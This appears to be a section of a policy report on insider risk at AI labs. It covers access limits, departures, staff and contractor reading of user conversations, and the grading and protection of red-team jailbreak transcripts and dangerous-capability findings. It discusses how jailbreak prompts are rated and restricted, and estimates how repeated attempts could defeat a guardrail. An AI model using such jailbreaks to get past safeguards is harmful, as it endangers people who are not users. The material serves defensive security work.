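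Shortening the access list and limiting each person's time both matter. Cutting the list from 400 people to 30 but leaving their access on all year gives 10,950 person-days of access, while keeping all 400 but limiting each to 40 days gives 16,000.

Risk may fall less than exposure. An impulsive snooper may lose interest if access is closed, so the fall in person-days is a fair guide to the fall in risk from snoopers. A patient spy among the 30 will wait for a day when access is open, so the number of people with access matters most against spies. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that at least one of the 5 potential misusers has access falls from about 34% to about 3%, an elevenfold reduction, while person-days fall more than a hundredfold.

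Person-days also leave out how much one person can copy in a day. Alzabarah opened about 5,500 accounts in one day, which would count as one person-day. A lab can add a daily limit to the calculation. If each of the 400 people could open 5,000 conversations a day, together they could open conversations up to 730 million times a year. With 30 people, 40 days each and a limit of 50 a day, the maximum is 60,000. The limit doesn't protect a dangerous-capability finding that fits on one page. Neither figure includes the copies people made before the lab tightened its rules, or what they remember.

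### RAND's security levels

RAND's work offers labs a common scale for how much protection is enough. The first version, from RAND (2024), covered only the theft of model weights and set five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. As with safety data, people keep these insights in documents, discuss them in meetings and remember them after they leave work.

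| Level | Attackers a lab could probably stop | Some access measures in the 2026 extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 | Private test copies of models for internal use |
| 2 | A lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Access by role, sharing within the teams that need the material, a set exit procedure |
| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | Time-limited privileged access, sensitivity labels, named groups for each set of secrets |
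| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 people and $10 million | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights, checks on people leaving secure rooms |
| 5 | Top-priority state operations, with about 1,000 people and $1 billion | No one works in more than one of the most secret groups, and no remote work |

Each of RAND's levels builds on the one before, and RAND claims only that a defence at level 5 could plausibly work. Level 3 is the first to cover insider threats, so a lab that stops at level 2 has good general security but is not considered defended against its own staff on this scale. Some level 2 measures still help against insiders, including the exit procedure and whistleblower protection.

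The scale is based on expert judgement. Twenty specialists in AI and security contributed to the 2026 extension, partly by rating which attacks were feasible and which defences were adequate. No one has compared theft at labs at different levels. The specialists largely agreed about the first two levels and about dividing secrets among small groups, but disagreed about whether the stronger measures were worth the loss of productivity and collaboration.

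Much of this carries over to dangerous-capability findings and to the prompts that defeat guardrails. Both can be short enough to say aloud, so a lab has to limit who learns them as well as who can open the file. User conversations fit the scale less well. RAND sorts attackers mainly by the people, time and money they can put into a theft. A jealous former partner who works at the lab needs almost none of these to misuse a conversation. Such a person would rank with the amateurs by budget, but is a level 3 insider because they are an employee with a login. A lab should therefore protect conversations according to how much their misuse could harm the user, and not wait until it expects a well-funded attacker.

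Dividing secrets among small groups is also more harmful to safety work than to product engineering, because a researcher may recognise a danger only by putting together two results from different teams. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most secret groups, so no researcher could combine results held separately by two of them.

### When people change jobs

Old permissions accumulate because nobody has a reason to complain about them. A tester who moves to a product team and cannot open the product files will soon ask for access, but will probably not notice that they can still open the red-team transcripts. After three moves, one employee may be able to read a combination of records that no single role would justify. Managers spread the problem when they ask for a new recruit to have the same access as that employee.

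NIST advises confirming that staff who transfer still need their existing access. Treating a transfer as a departure followed by a new hire is safer. Every old permission then ends on the day of the move, except those needed for a handover, which expire after perhaps two weeks. The lab also has to check outside the main permission system, since access can survive in chat channels, shared links, saved passwords for software, or permission to read a former manager's mailbox.

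Access for contractors and outside evaluators needs firmer end dates. When a contractor reassigns one of its workers, the lab's personnel system may never show the change. Each outside account should have a named employee responsible for it and an expiry date no later than the end of the contract. Monthly renewal would be better for any account that can open conversations or harmful outputs.

### Departures and the case of Xuechen Li

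When someone leaves, the lab has to close their accounts, end any running sessions, recover devices and change any password they shared. If the person is being dismissed, the lab should do this during the meeting where they are told. Someone who resigns may need access for a few weeks to hand over work, but they seldom need all the data they used before.

A lawsuit by xAI shows why removing access promptly can still be too late. Xuechen Li, one of the company's first engineers, had access to components across its whole technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, after renaming and compressing them, and deleted system logs to hide it. He resigned on 28 July to join OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate that he had returned everything. xAI found the copying on 11 August, during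 what it calls a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. It says he admitted taking the files, in writing and with his lawyer present.

If that account is right, cutting off Li's access the moment he resigned would have been three days too late. The certificate falsely reassured xAI, much as Linwei Ding's signed statement did Google. Checking the logs sooner would have given xAI a better chance to respond, because Li worked there for another seven days after the alleged copying and the company could have questioned him before he left. Blocking the upload would have been better still, and would not have stopped him from doing his job.

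Narrower access might have reduced the loss, though it is not clear by how much. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, xAI said in a later lawsuit that it restricted its model's code to a small group, limited transfers to outside systems and monitored unusual downloads. Li was presumably in that group, and limiting access to the people who build a model does not stop one of them from taking its code.

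The courts gave xAI a quick but limited remedy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), issued on 2 September, required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from generative AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. OpenAI withdrew its job offer before he started, according to Beck Reed Riden. By February 2026 the FBI was also investigating him, according to the same firm's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*.

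On 15 June 2026 the judge permanently dismissed the later lawsuit, against OpenAI itself, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Li himself had stolen anything.

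A court can order a former employee to delete files but cannot remove what they know. According to Beck Reed Riden, courts in California, where many AI companies are based, also do not assume that a former employee will inevitably use an old employer's secrets in a similar new job. A lab that has told a departing researcher about a dangerous capability therefore depends on that person's discretion, and can limit only how many people it tells.

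### Delay, workarounds and automatic approval

Approvals can take little time if a lab keeps its strictest rules for its most sensitive data. Suppose the 30 people in the earlier example take their 40 days of access in blocks of five, making 240 requests a year in total. If each request takes an approver ten minutes, the approvals take 40 hours a year. If staff also wait half a day for each answer, the lab loses 120 working days a year, far more time than the approvals take. Under the same procedure, 400 people each making a request every week would produce about 20,000 requests a year and more than 3,000 hours of approvals.

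When access requests take too long, people work around them. A tester asks a colleague to paste the transcript into a chat, a team shares one login, or an engineer downloads a month's data because next week's request might fail. With each workaround, the official exposure figure stays low while more people see the data and the logs record the wrong person. The lab should record how long requests take and treat slow answers as a security fault. The system can automatically approve routine requests for less harmful data, provided that it records the purpose and the permission still expires.

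Approvers also tire. Nearly everyone who asks for access is honest, so an approver who says yes to everything will nearly always be right and soon has little reason to read the requests. A record of 240 approvals and no refusals could mean that the requests were careful or that the approver was inattentive. One way to tell is to send an occasional test request with a poor justification, having told approvers that such tests happen. Showing the approver how many records the person wants and what they opened last time also helps.

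Tight access harms safety work most by reducing the number of people who can object. If ten people know about a dangerous finding and all ten report to the manager who wants to release the model, the finding is easy to bury. At least one reader should be outside that chain of command and have the authority to take the finding to the board. A wider group of safety staff could see a list of findings and their severity, but not the methods. Even a list entry would reveal too much about findings like the cryptographic weaknesses, so the independent reader has to be enough for those.

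## Staff access to user conversations

Even a lab that tightly limits access needs a few people to read private conversations. Software can flag a message about violence, but a person has to judge whether its author is planning a crime or writing a novel, and whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over an account whose owner later carried out a mass shooting.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

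A ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence to the chatbot over several days. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's automated system flagged the messages and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged managers to contact the Canadian police. Managers saw no credible and imminent threat, so OpenAI banned the account and did not tell anyone outside the company. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police. It later found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. It also loosened its criteria for police referrals so that a similar case would now qualify.

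The reviewers had the evidence eight months before the attack. They disagreed about how much certainty a referral should require, and letting more employees read conversations would not have settled that. One case is a poor basis for choosing that threshold. Many people who write about violence never hurt anyone, and a mistaken referral can send armed police to their door. OpenAI had already confirmed that its reviewers could pass urgent threats to the police, and Storyboard18 reported that critics warned the practice might backfire.

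The public learned of the internal debate because people who knew about it told a newspaper. They disclosed something about a user's private conversations, but it is hard to argue that they should have kept quiet.

### What five companies promise

All five large consumer chatbot companies compared here acknowledge that people may read some conversations. OpenAI gives the clearest list of reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping a user or fixing a fault, handling legal matters, and improving its models unless the user has opted out. It promises to log all access to user content.

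Anthropic's default is the opposite, and its staff cannot open a consumer's conversation unless the user has agreed to share it as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy. But if a user allows training on their chats, a small number of people involved in training can also have access after software has removed the link to the user's account, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Someone who read only the page describing the default would underestimate how many employees could see their chats.

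Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Turning off the setting that saves activity stops reviewers from using future chats to improve Google's services, except those submitted with feedback. Reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons.

Meta's wording is looser. *Privacy Matters* (2023) mentions "automated technology and people", and the *Privacy Policy* allows manual review "in some cases". Meta is more specific about voice conversations on its Quest headsets, for which it promises vetted and trained reviewers, monitored systems and a change to the pitch of the speaker's voice.

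xAI now operates as SpaceXSI. In an FAQ for consumers, xAI (2025) promised that only "a limited number" of authorised staff might review conversations. That phrase is missing from the equivalent passage in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which permits review by authorised personnel. The two documents have different purposes, so the omission does not prove that more people have access.

| Company | Who may read | Main stated purposes | How long the company keeps conversations |
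|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A limited number of staff and service providers | Abuse, security, support, legal matters, model improvement | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | Designated safety staff, and a few training staff if the user allows training | Policy enforcement, feedback, model improvement | Up to 30 days after deletion, but 2 years if flagged and up to 5 if used for training |
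| Google | Trained reviewers, including service providers' staff | Service improvement, safety, enforcement of terms | 18 months by default, but up to 3 years once reviewed |
| Meta (voice on Quest) | Vetted and trained reviewers | Product improvement | Recordings stay in storage if the user has enabled it |
| SpaceXSI | Authorised personnel | Product improvement, security, misuse, legal duties | Up to 30 days after a deletion request, unless the law requires longer |

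Conversations that staff have read are often kept the longest. Google keeps a reviewed chat for up to three years even if the user deletes it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps conversations flagged by its safety systems for up to two years and the scores from those systems for up to seven. There are good reasons to keep evidence of abuse, but automatic filters also flag innocent people. A woman who deletes her messages about a violent husband may reasonably believe they are gone when a copy still exists.

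### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can sometimes measure what a product collects. In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, a coding tool from the same company as the Grok chatbot, was uploading far more of users' data than it needed. In one test the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, promised to delete all the uploaded data. The researcher could measure the upload because it left the user's computer, but deletion happens on the company's machines, where users cannot check it.

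Staff access to conversations is just as hard to see from outside. A user cannot find out how many employees have access, inspect the log or learn whether anyone has opened a particular conversation. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined AI developers' privacy policies and found long retention periods and a general lack of transparency and accountability, according to Stanford HAI. American regulators can treat a broken published promise as deception, but only if they find out it was broken.

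Large business customers have obtained stronger limits on staff access. To detect attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, even for businesses that had previously paid for no retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody could read the retained conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and they could not alter the log. Eligible organisations could also see audit logs of access to their data.

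Many customers in regulated industries still found the policy hard to accept. In August, OpenAI offered an alternative, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software looks for misuse across related conversations, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of any problem. The customer either stores the conversations or holds the keys that decrypt them. An exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for people to review because the law requires it to report them.

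Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic changed course about two weeks later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out the new arrangement, in which businesses can store the data themselves and have their own employees investigate alerts. A bank that controls the storage and the keys no longer has to rely on Anthropic's rules about which Anthropic employees may view the data, though it must still trust the monitoring software. The weakness is that a customer misusing the model would receive the alerts about its own conduct.

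Consumers have no comparable protection. A lab could give them some by telling them when an employee has opened one of their conversations, and why. Estonia already lets patients see who has viewed their electronic health records. The lab would have to delay the notice during an investigation, since an immediate one would warn a suspect, but it could send most notices within weeks. Users could then catch snooping that the lab had missed.

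### Reducing how much people read

Automated flagging lets reviewers ignore almost all conversations, but they still read many harmless ones. Suppose users hold 10 million conversations in a day, and 100 contain a serious threat. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would give reviewers about 10,000 harmless conversations to read. A second, slower model could check the flagged conversations first. If it forwarded nine-tenths of the real threats and a twentieth of the harmless conversations, reviewers would read about 580 conversations instead of 10,090, but they would miss nine more threats. The lab has to decide whether reading fewer harmless conversations justifies missing those threats, and it should decide differently for spam than for plans to kill someone.

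Staff don't need to read individual conversations to learn how people use a model in general. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose (Tamkin et al., 2024). A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that are too small, and a final check removes descriptions that might identify someone. An analyst could learn that thousands of people had asked for help leaving a violent partner, without seeing which town any of them lived in or when they planned to leave.

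The minimum group size has to apply to users as well as conversations. Otherwise, a group could consist entirely of one user's fifty conversations about their divorce. Even a group with many users can be revealing if they all work for the same small company, so the final check is also necessary.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy steps by having a model look for private details at each stage, and few remained by the end. They also ran Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Those results are encouraging, but a model that grades another model's work may overlook the same details. Anthropic promises that its employees get no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio for research or to study general patterns of use. Safety investigations are different because authorised staff have to trace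 a finding back to particular accounts to act on it. In one investigation, Clio exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

When an employee has to read a conversation, the lab can hide the account name and the identifying details in the text. Hiding the account name stops an employee from looking up a former partner, as long as the review tool can't search by name or e-mail address. Software can also remove many of the identifying details that users type themselves. In April 2026, OpenAI released a model that it says can find and redact names and bank account numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Its weights are public, so other labs can use it too. Abuse investigators will sometimes need the original text, and should have to request it separately.

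Requiring staff to write a reason each time they open a conversation helps only if the reasons are specific. Røstad and Edsberg's *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006) covers a hospital where staff could override the normal limits on patient records by giving a reason. Staff used the override so often that it was no longer an exception. Many chose a standard or uninformative reason, and the log was too large for anyone to check for misuse.

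A lab could easily repeat that mistake with the emergency access described earlier. Someone outside the investigator's team should review each emergency opening, and the lab should track what share of all openings are emergencies. If it is a third, the ordinary route is probably too slow, and time-limited access has become optional in practice.

### Ring and the employee who watched customers

Ring, a maker of home security cameras that Amazon bought in 2018, is one of the best-documented examples of staff snooping on customers. In a May 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Ring had given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, access to every customer's videos. Between June and August 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women. He searched for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom",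 and often watched for an hour or more a day.

A female colleague reported him. According to the FTC, her supervisor replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts, and escalated the report only after noticing that he was watching only "pretty girls". Ring eventually dismissed him and restricted access. It could not establish how many other employees had done the same, because it had not monitored which employees watched which videos. Without admitting the allegations, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete certain videos and the products it had developed from them.

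The supervisor's mistake is understandable, and a lab could make it too, because snooping looks like work when hundreds of people may open any conversation for any reason. Limits on access would have kept most of Ring's staff away from the videos and made the remaining lookups easier to judge. Labs should also worry about search tools. Ring's employee could search only short camera names, but someone who can search the full text of conversations can look for a neighbour's street, a diagnosis or the word "affair".

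### A hospital trial of warning e-mails

Hospitals have struggled for years with employees who look up the records of relatives, colleagues and celebrities. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai tested an inexpensive response at a large American academic hospital, in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (JAMA Network Open, 2022). Monitoring software identified 444 employees who had opened patient records without authorisation in 2018. The hospital sent a warning e-mail to 219 of them and nothing to the other 225. Only 4 of the warned employees (about 2%) did it again, compared with 90 (40%) of those who received no warning.

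The difference is too large to be chance, but the researchers describe the trial as nonrandomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The trial also covered only one hospital. Culbertson ran Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of access, and so had a commercial interest in the result. The researchers could count only the repeats that the software detected, and some warned employees may have become more careful to avoid detection.

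For labs, the 40% may be the more useful figure. Employees who snoop and hear nothing seem quite likely to continue, so a log that nobody acts on will deter few of them. A quick, neutral message, such as "You opened this conversation without a matching case. Please tell us why", would probably discourage many curious employees at a lab as well. It would also give innocent employees a chance to explain before anyone accused them.

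The result offers little evidence about how spies would respond to a warning. Someone in Ahmad Abouammo's position at Twitter, paid by a foreign official for private details, has a strong reason to continue after a warning and would learn from it which lookups attract attention. A lab should therefore send the message automatically only for small, isolated lapses, and investigate large or unusual ones without alerting the employee.

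A warning comes only after someone has read a conversation, when the harm may already be done. Hospital software can check each lookup against appointments and ward assignments, but a lab has no similar data unless investigators record which case they are working on each time they open a conversation. Few labs could repeat the trial, because a lab with 30 authorised readers would probably have too few lapses to compare.

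### Contractors who read chats

People the lab does not employ do much of the reading of user conversations. They rate a model's answers, label conversations for training or decide whether a message breaks the rules. In August 2025 Business Insider interviewed four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot. Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Outlier, two companies that supply people to train AI. According to Smith (2025), the workers had seen users' real names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Two had seen selfies that users had sent to the chatbot, according to Shibu (2025) in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*.

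Meta replied that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle it. The four workers' accounts show that personal details reached people who needed only to judge the quality of an answer, but they are too few to establish how common this was across all of Meta's projects.

Facebook (now Meta) had a similar problem six years earlier. It paid hundreds of contractors to transcribe users' audio without telling them where the recordings came from or why it wanted them. Some found the work troubling but spoke to reporters anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, according to *Facebook Stops Recording Users’ Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns* (Frier, 2019). The secrecy removed a useful check, because workers who do not know a task's purpose cannot tell when it is excessive. Those who fear dismissal are also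 unlikely to report excessive tasks.

A lab can settle many of these matters in the contract. European data protection law already requires companies that handle personal data for someone else to follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential, obtain permission before subcontracting, return or delete the data at the end, and allow audits. A lab can go further and require contractors to

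- name every worker with access and report departures the same day
- work only in the lab's own review tool, which blocks downloads and records each opening
- report suspected misuse within 24 hours
- give workers the purpose of each project and a way to raise concerns directly with the lab, without losing work for doing so.

The last requirement matters because a contractor's managers have a commercial reason to hide problems from the client. This requirement costs little. Supervised offices cost more than letting people work from home, and they exclude some good workers. Paying for these offices makes sense when reviewers must see identifiable conversations, as in a serious abuse case. For ordinary rating work, the lab can remove identifying details before it sends the chats.

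None of these terms can stop a worker at home from photographing a screen, and suing someone who earns a few dollars per task will not compensate the user. The lab should therefore check a random sample of each batch for personal details that the redaction software missed. If one chat in fifty still contains a phone number, a batch of 10,000 would expose about 200 people, and the lab should fix the software before sending the batch.

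## Red-team outputs and dangerous-capability findings

A leaked conversation mostly harms the person who wrote it, while a leaked jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's guardrails) or weapons finding can harm people who have never used a chatbot. Several protections that suit conversations therefore don't work for these materials. Hiding users' names from a reviewer doesn't make dangerous instructions safe. A lab can tell a user that an employee opened her messages, but it can't notify the people a stolen finding will hurt because it can't know who they will be.

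A lab should measure the exposure of a short secret by counting everyone who has ever read it. Person-days are a misleading measure because readers can remember the secret and repeat it. If a group of ten replaces two members every quarter, 34 people will know the secret after three years, although only ten have access on any given day. Rotating staff through such a group, which is good practice in many kinds of security work, increases this exposure.

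### Grading an item

Most red-team outputs are fairly harmless, so a lab needs a quick way to pick out the dangerous ones. One workable method is to score each item from 0 to 2 on how specific, how new and how usable it is.

| Score | Specific | New | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | States only whether or how often something happened | Anyone can find it in public sources | Gives a reader no practical help |
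| 1 | Names a target or a general approach | A specialist could piece it together | Helps a skilled person who has time and equipment |
| 2 | Gives exact wording or steps | Probably unknown outside the lab | Works for almost anyone at once |

All safety staff can see items with a total score of 0 to 2, only the project team can see those with 3 or 4, and only a small named group can see those with 5 or 6. The top grade should apply only where misuse could injure people or damage systems that many people depend on. A prompt that makes a model recite song lyrics might score 6, but it doesn't need that level of restriction.

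Three invented items show how the scoring works.

| Item | Specific | New | Usable | Total | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statistic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | All safety staff |
| Jailbreak transcript, fault not yet repaired | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Small named group |
| Weapons-relevant result | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Small named group |

Suppose a model refused 97% of 2,000 test requests for help with weapons. An attacker could infer that persistence might work, because if every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But attackers already know that guardrails sometimes fail, and they can't learn from the figure which requests got through. A breakdown by topic needs its own sensitivity grade because it could show them where the guardrails are weakest.

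The transcript contains a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards and the answer it produced. The answer alone might score 2 if it only repeats a textbook, but the prompt scores 6, so the whole transcript gets a 6. The prompt's score falls once engineers fix the flaw it exploits. Before lowering the transcript's score, the lab should check whether the prompt still works on older versions of the model or on other companies' models.

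The weapons-relevant result is a report that a model helped beginners past a stage of the work where they usually get stuck. The report identifies the stage and the help the model gave. It scores 1 for usability because a reader would still need materials, equipment and practice. Its total is lower than the transcript's, but it needs protection for longer because the technique it reveals will still work after engineers have repaired the guardrail.

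The accuracy of these scores depends on who assigns them. A safety researcher may not know what is new in virology, so a specialist in the hazard should also score the item, and the lab should use the higher score until the two have discussed it. Scores also tend to rise over time because people are rarely blamed for being too strict. If every top score expired after perhaps six months, someone would have to justify keeping it. The lab should also watch for harmless items that become dangerous together, such as a table of refusal rates by topic and a list of the prompts tested.

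### Handling the highest grade

The named group should include only people whose tasks require access to the finding, and one person should own the list. For an unfixed jailbreak, the group would include the testers who found it, the engineers fixing it and a reader outside their chain of command. Because people can't unlearn a finding, the owner should prefer to assign new tasks to existing members rather than add people.

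Members should be able to read the item but not copy it. The software can block downloads and printing, and can display the reader's name across the text so that a photograph of the screen can be traced to that reader. For the most dangerous items, the lab can require members to read them in a designated room and leave their phones outside. It should also search that room for recording devices, as the OpenAI case suggests.

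Separate storage keeps sensitive red-team outputs and capability findings out of the shared code repository, workplace chat, internal search and the material that AI assistants can read. The store needs its own administrators, or everyone who runs the main system will have access too. The lab also has to put working tools inside it. An engineer repairing a guardrail may need to run a prompt hundreds of times with small changes, and will copy the prompt somewhere more convenient if the store only displays text.

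Everyone else gets a summary. Staff planning a release may need to know only that the model gives beginners meaningful help with one kind of weapon, and that a stronger filter has to be in place before release. This summary scores about 2. A member of the group who doesn't report to the writer should confirm in writing that the summary is fair, to keep the writer from playing down the danger.

### How the United States vets people who handle pathogens

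None of these measures helps much if a member of the named group is the threat. Gekker and colleagues list vetting staff for access to sensitive AI capabilities as a priority, though the experts they consulted did not rank it in the top ten. The closest working model for such vetting is the US system for laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the government calls select agents.

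Most of the system dates from a law that Congress passed in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Anyone who wants access must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. The FBI searches its databases for specific grounds to exclude the applicant, including a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use, past commitment to a mental institution, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and suspected links to terrorism. Approval lasts at most three years.

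Since 2012 the rules have set extra requirements for the agents most suited to deliberate misuse, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The laboratory must assess each person's suitability before granting access and for as long as the access lasts. It must also have a procedure for staff to report their own problems and those of colleagues, and train them to use it. The laboratory decides much of what suitability means. In practice, it may check references, interview the candidate and ask supervisors for their views.

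There is little evidence about how well staff reliability programmes work. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reported on whether to set up a national programme for scientists who work with dangerous biological agents. It found too little evidence that such programmes stop insiders from causing harm to justify the burden on research. The government still added suitability rules for people who work with the most dangerous agents.

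Security rules may place a large burden on research. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. Research funding per paper rose twofold to fivefold. The rules probably don't explain the whole increase, because funding also surged after the 2001 attacks and brought in newcomers who needed time to produce results.

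An AI lab could adopt the suitability review immediately, but it could not copy the FBI assessment, which exists because a statute requires it. The system also protects physical samples, which are easier to guard than findings. A laboratory can count its vials and lock the freezer, and a scientist who loses access can no longer take a sample.

### The Bruce Ivins case

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and sickened 17 others. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades at the US Army's research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He had a security clearance, and his job gave him good reason to handle the spores. He also helped the FBI examine the powder from one of the letters.

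Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no jury ever heard the evidence. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010. A year later, a National Research Council committee that reviewed the laboratory work found that the spores in the letters were consistent with a flask in his charge, but that the science alone could not establish where they came from. Some of his colleagues never accepted that he was guilty.

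His fitness for access is easier to judge than his guilt. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who had studied his medical records with a court's permission reported that he had burgled sorority houses as a younger man and had told a counsellor in 2000 about a plan to poison a young woman. According to the panel, this history would have disqualified him from his clearance if the Army had known of it, and much of it was in records the Army had the right to request. But the panel already knew that the FBI considered him a murderer, which makes warning signs easier to see.

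The FBI's assessment would probably not have excluded him. It checks for convictions and formal psychiatric commitments, and he had neither in 2001. He kept working with anthrax until late 2007, several years after the assessments began, so he presumably passed one. A suitability review might have excluded him, but only if someone had requested the records and read them. Reports from colleagues would have helped less, because much of his worst behaviour was known mainly to the people treating him.

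Labs should be careful with medical records. If employees believe they could lose their access for seeing a therapist, some will stop going, and the lab will have more distressed people in sensitive posts and know less about them. It is safer to let staff step back from dangerous material for a while without explaining why or losing their jobs.

Physical controls would have depended less on anyone's judgement of Ivins's character. Prosecutors said door records showed him alone in the laboratory on an unusual number of nights shortly before the letters went out. A rule against working alone with the spores would have put a colleague in the room. An AI lab can apply the same rule by requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens a highest-grade finding.

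The FBI also spent years investigating an innocent man, Steven Hatfill, a former scientist at the same institute, and the attorney general publicly called him a person of interest. The government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million. Hatfill had relevant expertise and matched what investigators expected, as would many innocent people in such a small field.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

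The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography offer a rare look at how labs handle their most sensitive findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private discussions with the government had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

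Accounts differ on whether all three companies then paused. Two anonymous sources said they all had at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all three did. The joint statement Anthropic and OpenAI published on 5 December does not mention a pause.

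According to the statement, the companies have limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only by staff, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Labs could easily overlook these internal models, but restricting access to a document achieves little if an employee outside the named group can use an unreleased model to find the same weakness again.

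The government gave the public a summary. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, these methods rest on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Organisations could act on the NSA's advice without knowing how an attack would work. The two companies moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. But even the summary caused a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

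The NSA is considering further measures, according to Geo News, including government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work and giving the agency the first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Governments have often required clearances of companies doing secret work for them, but have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

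Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, objects to slowing the research. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use. But she argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses. The joint statement cites her argument with approval.

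Her distinction between restricting disclosure and slowing research is also useful outside cryptography. A lab can keep a finding within a small group while that group works on it as fast as it can. Stopping the work protects the secret only if nobody else is likely to find it, and anyone with a capable model could find a weakness in published mathematics. Pausing makes more sense for a finding that depends on something only the lab has, such as its own experimental results.

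### When secrecy delays the repair

Secrecy gives defenders time to repair a weakness, so a restriction that slows the repair can defeat its own purpose. Suppose a hostile group has a 5% chance each month of discovering the weakness independently. If defenders need six months to replace the vulnerable systems, the group has about a 26% chance of finding it before they finish. If the restriction excludes so many experts that the work takes a year, the chance rises to about 46%. The restriction is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of theft by more than this increase of about 20 percentage points.

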